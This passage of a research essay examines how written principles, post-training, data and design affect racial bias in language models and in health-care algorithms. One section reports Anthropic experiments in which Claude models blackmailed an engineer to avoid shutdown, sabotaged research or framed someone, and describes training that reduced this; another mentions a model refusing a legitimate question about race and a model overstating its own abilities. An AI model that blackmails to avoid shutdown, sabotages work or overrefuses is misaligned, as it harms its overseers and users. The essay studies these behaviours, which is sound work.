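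Later, the newly trained model answers the same question twice. Answer A is that there is no way to tell, and answer B is that it's probably the Black family, though every family is different. The feedback model compares the two for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. The developers take the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text and divide each by their total, so 0.54 and 0.06 would become 0.9 and 0.1. The preference model learns from these numbers to score answer A higher, and reinforcement learning makes answers like A more likely. After this training, the answering model needs no instruction about race in the prompt.

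Principles are drawn at random, so a question about race won't always be paired with one that mentions racism. Six of the 16 principles for rewriting mention it. With four draws, about 85% of prompts would get at least one of those six (1 − (10/16)⁴). Only three of the 16 principles for comparing answers mention racism, so the feedback model judges most pairs by a more general standard, such as which answer is less harmful or more friendly. An openly racist answer would probably lose by those standards too, but a stereotype in friendly language might not.

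The method also relies on the feedback model to identify stereotypes, and that model learned what "stereotype" means from ordinary text. Bai and colleagues found that the written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. A better answer is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly identified what was wrong with the original.

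Crowdworkers who talked to the models judged those trained on written principles more harmless than those trained on people's judgements of harm. But "harmless" covered crime, violence and dangerous advice as well as racism, so the result does not measure racial bias. The sample answers about race are more informative. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, a model trained on human judgements refused to respond, while the model trained on principles described racial disparities in arrests, charges and sentences. When asked whether one can trust Asians, the same model reasonably objected to the stereotype, but also encouraged the user to become an equal opportunity employer and suggested therapy. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage such overreactions, and thought this helped.

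Constitutional AI makes the two views of guidelines harder to tell apart, because it uses written principles to produce new training data. Supporters of guidelines can say that the principles determined which answers counted as better, while critics can say that the bias fell only because the data changed. Both are right, but the method is still a success for written principles if changing their wording changes the bias.

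### A constitution written by the public

Huang and colleagues tested this by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Standard" constitution was the list of principles Anthropic was then using for Claude. The "Public" constitution came from 1,002 American adults, whom the researchers chose to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family.

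The participants used a website to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 examples as a guide. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, leaving 275.

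To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, whose members tended to vote alike. The score of a statement *s* is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*),

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of participants belong to group A. If 90% of group A and 85% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.77. If 99% of group A but only 60% of group B agree with another, it scores 0.59, even though more people overall support it (91% against 89%). The multiplication stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72, which gave the Public constitution the same number of distinct ideas as the Standard one, 95.

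Three statements against racism passed. One was the researchers' own example, that an AI should not say racist or sexist things. The other two opposed encouraging racism and discriminating by race or sexual preference. The researchers merged the three and reworded the result as an instruction for choosing between two answers, as the training method requires. They did the same with the other statements and produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in the Standard constitution. About half the concepts appeared in both sets.

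Participants agreed more about racism than about what to do about its effects. Two of the researchers' other examples, giving priority to marginalised communities and correcting historical injustices and systemic bias in the AI's decisions, did not reach the Public constitution. A statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion was also left out because too few participants supported it. The Public constitution therefore rules out discrimination but does not settle whether a model should ignore race or correct for disadvantage, the question that divides people over the fire department's exam.

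### Lower stereotype scores on all nine dimensions

On BBQ, the test with an "unknown" option, the Public model had a lower bias score than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, including race. It also scored lower than Claude Instant 1.2, the released model, on six of the nine. Huang and colleagues note that the reduction was comparatively large for disability, and suggest that the public's principle about accessibility may explain it. They don't discuss the size of the reduction for race.

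The lower scores came with almost no change in general ability. The Public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the Standard model answered 72.4%. On school mathematics problems, the Public model scored 85.6% and the Standard model scored 85.2%. People who talked to both models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

The scores fell on every dimension when only the constitution changed, which is evidence that the wording of principles matters. If bias depended only on the data and the design, the scores should have stayed about the same. But it isn't clear which words made the difference, and they may have had nothing to do with race.

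The Standard constitution was more explicit about racism than the Public one. Four of its 58 principles mention racism or racist answers, and another favours answers with fewer stereotypes. In the Public constitution, only two of the 75 principles mention race or racism, and none mentions stereotypes. If training drew the principles with equal probability, as in the original method, the feedback model applied a principle about race or stereotypes in about 9% of comparisons for the Standard model and 3% for the Public model. Yet the Public model scored lower on stereotyping, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the most specific rule against a bias worked best.

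A possible explanation is that the Public constitution puts more weight on objectivity. It favours factual answers and discourages giving information without high confidence that it is valid. A model trained to withhold unsupported claims would tend to choose "unknown" on BBQ, and so give fewer stereotyped answers about race, age and disability, even if it still had stereotyped associations. Consistent with this, the Public model more often declined to give political opinions. If this explanation is right, the improvement might not extend to hiring, where the model has to accept or reject each candidate and cannot answer "unknown".

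Chance could also have contributed, because Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution. The nine scores come from the same two models, and a model that happened to choose "unknown" more often would probably do better on every dimension. The odds of the Public model winning all nine comparisons by chance are therefore probably higher than the 1 in 512 they would be if each comparison were an independent coin toss.

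The experiment also didn't include a model trained without a constitution. Both models learned from principles against racism, so we can't tell how much either set reduced bias. A model trained without those principles might have scored worse than both, or somewhere between them.

This experiment used BBQ, which consists of short multiple-choice questions, and did not include a paired test on résumés or any other kind of decision. Anti-bias instructions also looked good in short tests, but some left large racial gaps once Karvonen and Marks added a company's details to the prompt.

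### Agreeing with a principle and following it

Huang and colleagues had no way to measure how well a model followed its constitution, but they asked the models questions related to particular principles, and some of the answers differed in the expected way. When they described the principle of giving information only when highly confident, the Public model agreed with it, while the Standard model, which had not been trained on that principle, replied that it did not have principles in that sense.

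Another answer shows why such agreement is poor evidence. The Public constitution favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes and improvement. When the researchers asked whether the model could learn new things, the Public model replied that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly answered that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new information. Training on this principle had apparently led the Public model to say it could learn, without giving it the ability. Training on a principle about fairness could likewise lead a model to describe itself as fair without changing its decisions, and tests that ask the model about race directly would miss this.

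The researchers also left the models to resolve conflicts between principles. The Public constitution includes principles for both being as helpful as possible to the user and treating everyone equally. An employer who asks for candidates who "fit our culture" may get different shortlists from models that weigh these principles differently.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares training data to the precedents a judge uses to reason about a new case. A developer can't train a model on every decision that might involve race, so a constitution is useful only if the model extends it to cases not covered in training. The most detailed recent evidence on whether models do this comes from Anthropic, but it is not about racial bias.

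*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

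| Extra training | Amount | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

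Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons helped much more. This supports Anthropic's decision to explain the values in its 2026 constitution instead of only listing them, at least for this kind of misconduct.

The advice data is the best evidence that the training carried over to different situations. In those examples, a person asks how to handle a difficult situation and the model gives a thoughtful answer, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and acts on its own. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated check for misconduct, where training on test-like dilemmas had helped little. A developer who trained only on test-like dilemmas could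 therefore have reported a near-perfect test score for a model that still misbehaved elsewhere.

To make the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it using the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. However, leaving out that step removes both the constitution's text and a round of editing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the text contributed. Rewriting the answers without the constitution would have been a useful control.

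They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, so further training doesn't necessarily erase the effect of written principles.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from gaps in post-training. Most of Claude's earlier safety training used ordinary conversations, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned as a base model, including stories about dangerous AIs. If racial bias works the same way, a model might treat people equally in the kinds of conversation it was trained on but fall back on old associations when it ranks applicants. That would fit Karvonen and Marks's results,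 but nobody has shown this is the cause.

In one of the tests, the model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This could matter for hiring tools, because companies often give a model another name or role, such as hiring manager, and the values it learned as Claude might then have less influence. A paired test that varied only the model's name would be a simple way to find out whether racial bias changes too.

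### Why the evidence from blackmail may not apply to race

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on blackmail, where the effects of some training data carried over and others did not, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical. Lindsey was not writing about racial bias either.

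Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to check whether a model applies a principle when it decides or only mentions it afterwards. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding with methods that inspect a model's internal activations, the same kind of information Karvonen and Marks edited to remove racial gaps.

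Training on principles is harder for racial bias than for blackmail because a racial gap in hiring shows up only when decisions are compared. Blackmail is visible in a single transcript, so Kutasov and colleagues could have a language model read thousands of examples and discard those in which the assistant misbehaved. The assistant itself can also recognise a threat. But a judge that compared the answers "yes" and "no" for one applicant would have no reason to prefer either. It would need to see the decisions on two versions of the same application, which the standard method doesn't provide.

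Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes "bias and integrity" among its standard safety evaluations, and describes the results of those evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Comparisons of successive models like this one can reveal a problem before release, but they can't show how training on the constitution affected bias.

A developer could test this directly by borrowing from both studies. It would train several matched models on advice to managers about fair hiring, adding a constitution's principles on discrimination for some models and principles on an unrelated subject, such as clear writing, for the others. No training example would involve choosing between applicants. The developer would then run a paired test on every model, using a real company's job description. A smaller racial gap in the models trained on the discrimination principles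 would show that written principles can affect kinds of decisions that were not in the training examples.

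## Does post-training remove racial bias, hide it or reverse it?

Without an experiment that isolates a constitution's effect on racial bias, the closest substitute is to compare models before and after post-training. Some developers release a model in both forms. Both come from the same base training, so any difference in how they treat race must come from post-training. But post-training includes examples and ratings as well as written principles, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about guidelines.

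The results also seem to contradict each other. In word tests, post-training has made a model reject racial stereotypes when asked directly but produce more of them when asked indirectly. In hiring tests, it has increased an advantage for Black candidates.

### Asking directly and asking indirectly

Psychologists have long known that people who reject a stereotype may still show it in indirect tests, such as sorting words quickly into pairs. Researchers call this implicit bias in both people and language models, though its causes may be quite different in a model. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, by Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025), adapted such tests for language models. Models that passed direct tests still showed bias in the indirect ones.

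*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, using 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and unpleasant things. A direct prompt asked whether the model agreed that black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An indirect prompt listed the two objects and told the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once.

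| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: gives "black" to the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the bias in the direct test but greatly increased it in the other, so a developer who used only the direct test would have reported a success.

The base model's 49.6% may not mean much, because developers don't train base models to answer questions, and a model that chose between "agree" and "disagree" at random would score about the same. Some of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may also come from the model following instructions more consistently, since a base model that often answers at random will score closer to 50% whatever associations it has.

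### Does "black" mean a race or a colour?

A more serious objection to the indirect test is that the model may take "black" and "white" as colours, since nothing in the prompt mentions people. Revolvers are often black, and English uses "black" for many bad things unrelated to race.

Sun and colleagues ran two controls. When they told the post-trained model to consider black and white purely as colours, it gave "black" to the negative word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it gave the Black name to the negative word 38.5% of the time, so it linked negative words with White names more often.

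They then looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B to see whether it registered "black" as a race. The method, called activation patching, copies the numbers that represent a word in one prompt into another prompt:

1. The researchers give the model the question "What does something refer to?", with "race" and "color" as the possible answers, and record the probability of each.
2. They run one of the indirect prompts and save the model's activations for "black" and "white".
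3. They run the question again, but replace the activations for "something" with the saved ones.
4. They subtract the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "color".

A positive score means that the model represents the word more as a colour than as a race, and a negative score means the opposite. In an invented example, the answers "color" and "race" both start at 40%. If the saved activations for "black" raise "color" to 55% and lower "race" to 35%, the score is 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20.

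In the post-trained model, "black" and "white" scored 0.188 in the indirect prompts, almost the same as the 0.189 they scored when the prompt said they were colours. The score for names was −0.345. In the base model, all three scores were close to zero, which suggests that it kept both meanings open. A different method, in which a model describes its own activations in words, gave a similar result for the 70B model. The post-trained version produced 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base version.

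Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the model blind to race when the context is ambiguous. They argue that a model activates what it learned in safety training and suppresses the stereotype only when it represents race, not just a colour.

To test this, they made the 8B model more aware of race. When they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", its indirect bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples in which the words referred to race cut the bias to 42.4%. The change was most effective in the model's early layers, and bias in direct questions fell too.

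These interventions show that the model's reading of the word affects its answer, but they don't fully establish the explanation. The 431 examples did more than define "black" as a race. One stated that White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of unequal enforcement and corporate bias. The model could have learned from such sentences that the topic was unfair treatment. Training on neutral sentences about race, such as census figures, would have been a useful control. The contrast found in the 70B model also doesn't describe the 8B model well, because the post-trained 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the stereotypes in direct questions before the extra training.

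The objection about colour is therefore partly right, as Sun and colleagues' own evidence shows. They still count the pairings as bias because their definition covers any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. That definition is reasonable for a chatbot whose readers may see "black" next to "guilty". But the pairings don't show that the model would treat a Black person worse, and the result with names suggests it might not. The rise to 91.4% is better evidence that the effects of post-training depend on whether the model recognises that a question is about race.

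Sun and colleagues reduced bias in a word test by adding race to a model's activations, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced it in a hiring test by removing race. These findings are compatible because the model in the word test did not detect that the question could be about race, while the models in the hiring test detected race and used it.

Newer models may also do better on indirect tests because many of them reason before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such reasoning cut implicit bias by up to 91%, depending on the type of model and the kind of bias. Results from a model that answers immediately, such as Llama 3, may therefore not apply to one that reasons first.

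### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect is a more realistic test than word pairs, because people reveal it whenever they write. Many Black Americans speak African American English, in which "she be working late" means she usually works late. A tenant who writes to a landlord's chatbot in this dialect has not mentioned race, but the model may still react to the dialect.

Researchers test this by adapting the matched guise technique, which sociolinguists developed in the 1960s. In the original, participants hear recordings of the same words in different accents and rate the speakers. To test a language model, researchers give it the same message in two dialects and ask what the writer is like.

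*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare African American English with Standard American English. According to the abstract, which the Inclusive Design Research Centre reproduces, the models' hidden stereotypes about speakers of African American English were more negative than any recorded in experiments on people. The models' open statements about African Americans were much more positive. In hypothetical decisions, the models were more likely to give speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback did not reduce the prejudice.

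These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are best read as early findings. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. All three had been through post-training meant partly to discourage racist text. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English version with the same intent. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness.

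The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap was larger when a model rated both versions side by side than when it rated them separately, though the increase was less consistent in some other Llama models. This matters for hiring because employers often want candidates ranked. Unlike the identical appeals in FairFund-Bench, texts in two dialects always look different, so comparing them may draw attention to the difference.

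Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results. But the studies tested slightly different things. Hofmann and colleagues' direct test was about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a tweet and deliberately avoided connecting it with a group of people. A model could have learned to describe Black people favourably while remaining biased against the way some of them write.

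Prompts meant to reduce the bias usually did, but the results varied with the wording and between runs. Training a model further to give both versions of a tweet the same score was more reliable. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

The tweets are also imperfect pairs. People wrote the African American English tweets for their own followers, and paid workers translated them into standard English. The translations may also be tidier, which could explain part of the gap in a trait such as "articulate". The researchers did not test base models, so they can't say whether post-training reduced the bias, increased it or left it unchanged.

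*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that models perform worse on African American English than on Standard American English, and that both base training and post-training contribute to the gap. Base models processed the dialects differently, and so did reward models, which score answers during post-training. Post-training can therefore add bias of its own. If a reward model gives the same content a lower score in one dialect than in another, reinforcement learning will push the language model toward the same preference, even if the developer's written principles forbid discrimination.

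Comparing only two dialects can't show whether a model reacts to race or to prestige. African American English is associated with Black speakers, and many people also look down on it as incorrect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed to separate the two explanations. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American dialects. A model that reacts mainly to race should mark down both Nigerian varieties, while one that reacts to prestige should mark down Pidgin and African American English but not Nigerian Standard English.

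Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They asked ten models to judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, which produced more than half a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. This confirms that dialect still affects the judgments of current open models, but the differences could come from either the race or the prestige associated with each dialect.

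### An advantage for Black candidates

Hiring tests suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models (9 base and 20 post-trained) on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data and made eight versions of each candidate's résumé, varying the race, gender and disability status explicitly stated near the top. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in qualifications as well.

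Because the candidates differed in several ways at once, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much weight each characteristic carried:

ln[*P*(A)/*P*(B)] = *w*₁ × (difference in race) + *w*₂ × (difference in education) + …

Here *P*(A) is the probability that the model picks candidate A, and *P*(B) is the probability that it picks B. A positive weight for race means the model favors Black candidates.

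Eighteen of the 20 post-trained models favoured Black candidates. The average weight was 0.079, which raises the odds of selection by 8%. If two candidates were otherwise identical, a model with this weight would pick the Black candidate about 52% of the time. The advantage was worth about as much as eight extra months of education. Disabled candidates faced a disadvantage of similar size.

To find out where this came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models. They report that post-training increased the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. The percentage is large mainly because the advantage started close to zero. Between otherwise identical candidates, the base models would have chosen the Black candidate 50.5% of the time, and the post-trained models 52.4%.

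The base models also barely responded to qualifications. They chose almost at random, so they couldn't discriminate much. The table shows the weights before and after post-training in the matched pairs.

| Characteristic | Weight before | Weight after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black rather than White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
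| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Having the technology skills in demand | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |

Post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything on the résumé. The effect of race grew only slightly more than that of any qualification. Being Black helped a candidate as much as about 2.4 months of work experience before post-training and 2.9 months after. On this measure the advantage grew by about a fifth, a much weaker finding than the 413% figure.

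Neither figure is precise, because the starting weight is so small. Two other statistical methods put the base models' weight for race at 0.010 and 0.004 instead of 0.019, which would make the relative increase larger. The direction is well supported, though. Nearly all the post-trained models tested, which are the kind employers would use, gave some advantage to Black candidates. It is harder to say whether post-training created a preference or made an existing one visible.

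The advantage varied among Black candidates. Post-trained models gave Black candidates more credit for general skills than they gave White candidates. But when a résumé showed no work experience, and so no evidence of those skills, the advantage in the matched models was only about half as large. Wang and colleagues compare this to how human employers stereotype candidates when they lack information. A paired test that used only experienced candidates would miss this difference.

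Wang and colleagues compare the models with human employers using a review of 169 experiments from several countries, in which Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White candidates. The language models gave Black candidates 9% more, calculated by a similar averaging method. The size of this contrast depends on the benchmark, since a large recent experiment on Fortune 500 companies found a disadvantage of only about 9%. The employers were also responding to individual applications, whereas the models chose between two candidates whose race was stated.

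### What might have produced the advantage

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo 3's public training data. Some of the safety examples in its post-training data discuss how a group is or should be treated, and some argue for the group's equal standing. The share of examples about the treatment of disabled people was 33% lower than the share about race, and the share arguing for equal standing was 40% lower. The models' activations showed a similar pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter version, post-training shifted the internal effect of a candidate's race in the candidate's favour, but by the final layer it had shifted the effect of disability against the candidate.

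If this explanation is right, training on text that argues for equal treatment led to unequal treatment. A model that sees many examples of people defending Black Americans against prejudice might learn that good answers favour Black Americans. That would be overcorrection, and anyone who writes principles or examples that mention only one direction of bias would risk causing it too.

The evidence for it is thin. It comes from comparing three groups in one model family, and race, gender and disability differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues point out that disability law requires accommodation as well as identical treatment, which is harder to learn from examples. A direct check would be to train two copies of a model on different amounts of text about racial equality, then run the same hiring test on both.

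### One older model that favoured White candidates

Gao and colleagues also found an advantage for Black candidates, but a smaller and less consistent one. Their June 2026 audit indicated race through names instead of stating it. Of the 14 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names. Its callback rate for them was 2.12 percentage points higher, a larger gap than the 1.6 points the experiment on Fortune 500 companies had found among human recruiters.

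Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The other four showed no clear gap. The largest advantage for Black names was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 0.16 points. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed almost no gap.

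Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for White candidates from their base training data, that later post-training overcorrected, and that newer methods have brought the models closer to neutral. This is plausible for OpenAI's models, but the evidence for the first step comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model had also been through post-training, so post-training doesn't always remove a preference for White names, and its effect must depend on what the training contained.

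Wang and colleagues' results don't fit the first step very well either, in which base training generally produces a preference for White candidates. On average, the nine base models they tested slightly favoured Black candidates. This doesn't refute the first step, because these models are newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and choose almost at random, which makes a preference hard to detect. Gao and colleagues did not test any base models.

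They also point out that preferring Black names is no fairer than preferring White ones. By that standard, GPT-5.4-mini did better than most of the models before it, with a gap of 0.14 points that could be due to chance. Post-training may have removed the model's bias in this test, but without results from its base model, we can't tell how much bias there was to remove.

### Why the direction changes from test to test

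A model can associate the word "black" with guilt, rate speakers of African American English as less intelligent and still prefer a Black candidate for a job. The tests for these biases signal race in different ways and use different tasks.

One explanation is that post-training teaches a response to race that the model produces only when it recognises race. A résumé that states "Black or African American" is easy to recognise, and a familiar name is fairly easy. A tweet in dialect or the bare word "black" is much less clear, so the older associations still affect the output. Sun and colleagues' control with names is the best evidence for this, because it changed only the signal of race and kept the model, the task and the negative words the same. The share of pairings that went against Black people fell from 91.4% to 38.5%. The explanation also fits Tamkin and colleagues' finding that Black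 people had a larger advantage when the prompt stated their race than when it only gave a name.

Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the bias against African American English grew when Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect. The task probably also matters. Hiring is a well-known setting for discrimination, and post-training data may contain many examples that resemble it. Rating whether a tweet is articulate looks more like marking an essay, where a model may have learned to reward standard grammar regardless of who wrote it.

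Even when the task is hiring and race is stated outright, the wording of a job advertisement can turn an advantage for non-White candidates into a disadvantage. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. They wrote two versions of 20 advertisements with the same job titles. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished professional style, which sociologists have found can work against candidates from less privileged backgrounds. This exclusionary wording substantially lowered the scores of non-White candidates. When the models played job seekers instead of recruiters, it also lowered the interest in applying that they expressed in non-White roles.

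The models may have been predicting what such a company wanted rather than showing a bias of their own, but the effect on a candidate would be the same. Karvonen and Marks still found an advantage for Black candidates after they removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description. They used mostly larger models and added no exclusionary language, so both results can be right.

Averages can also hide opposite effects within a racial group. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit by An and colleagues (2025), using more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant combined effect of race and gender. The difference may again come from the task, since An and colleagues had models score candidates, while Wang and colleagues had them choose between two.

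These differences matter more than the average to a company deciding whether post-training has made a model fair enough to use. A landlord whose tenants write in their own words should test the model on messages in different dialects, because good results with names on standard résumés would be weak evidence of how it treats those messages. An employer should test it with its own job advertisements, including the phrases about culture and fit that nobody had connected with race.

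## Does changing the data or the design remove bias?

An employer whose tests show a racial gap still has to close it. If bias comes from data and design, the gap should shrink when someone fixes the part that causes it, whatever principles the company has published. The best tests of this prediction come from health care, where researchers have replaced a faulty part and measured the result. There is less evidence on language models, and much of it concerns gender rather than race.

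### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its training objective and the patients' later medical records, as well as its recommendations, which are usually all that outsiders see.

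The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the programme. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

At the score where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

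The cause was the label the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was total medical spending. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how sick they were. The invented insurer's system, which kept its racial gap after the engineers deleted race, had the same fault.

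The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. That difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%. A guideline that only required a doctor to review the scores would therefore have done little to reduce the bias here.

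### What a new label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label. All three used the same hospital's data, without race. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
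|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. This is strong evidence that bias comes from data and design, because nothing else changed. The share was still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual health in the following year, something no algorithm can predict perfectly.

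The researchers also contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Together they tried a new label, an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The 84% figure measures bias by counting chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a measure of health, so some improvement on that count was likely. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the label and the count both miss the same illnesses. The figure also comes from running a new model on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received extra care or whether their health improved.

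In June 2026, the health policy research organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer for a podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, about the industry's progress since the study. In November, Runquist (2026) warned in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that hospitals were adopting AI faster than they were adopting the governance needed to detect unequal results.

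*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a measure for finding biased labels, on the same three labels. The records of only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, were enough to identify the least biased of the three. A hospital could run such a check before training a full model, but someone would still have to think of the alternative labels.

### Removing race from the kidney equation

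A written rule changed the design of the equation used to estimate kidney function, and researchers could then count the effect on patients. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. They usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20.

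Two widely used equations also adjusted for race. One multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159 and the other by 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people, and the equations' developers treated part of the difference as unrelated to kidney function. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* notes that the adjustment was partly meant to reflect differences in muscle mass, which may not apply to every Black patient, especially those who are frail or have kidney disease.

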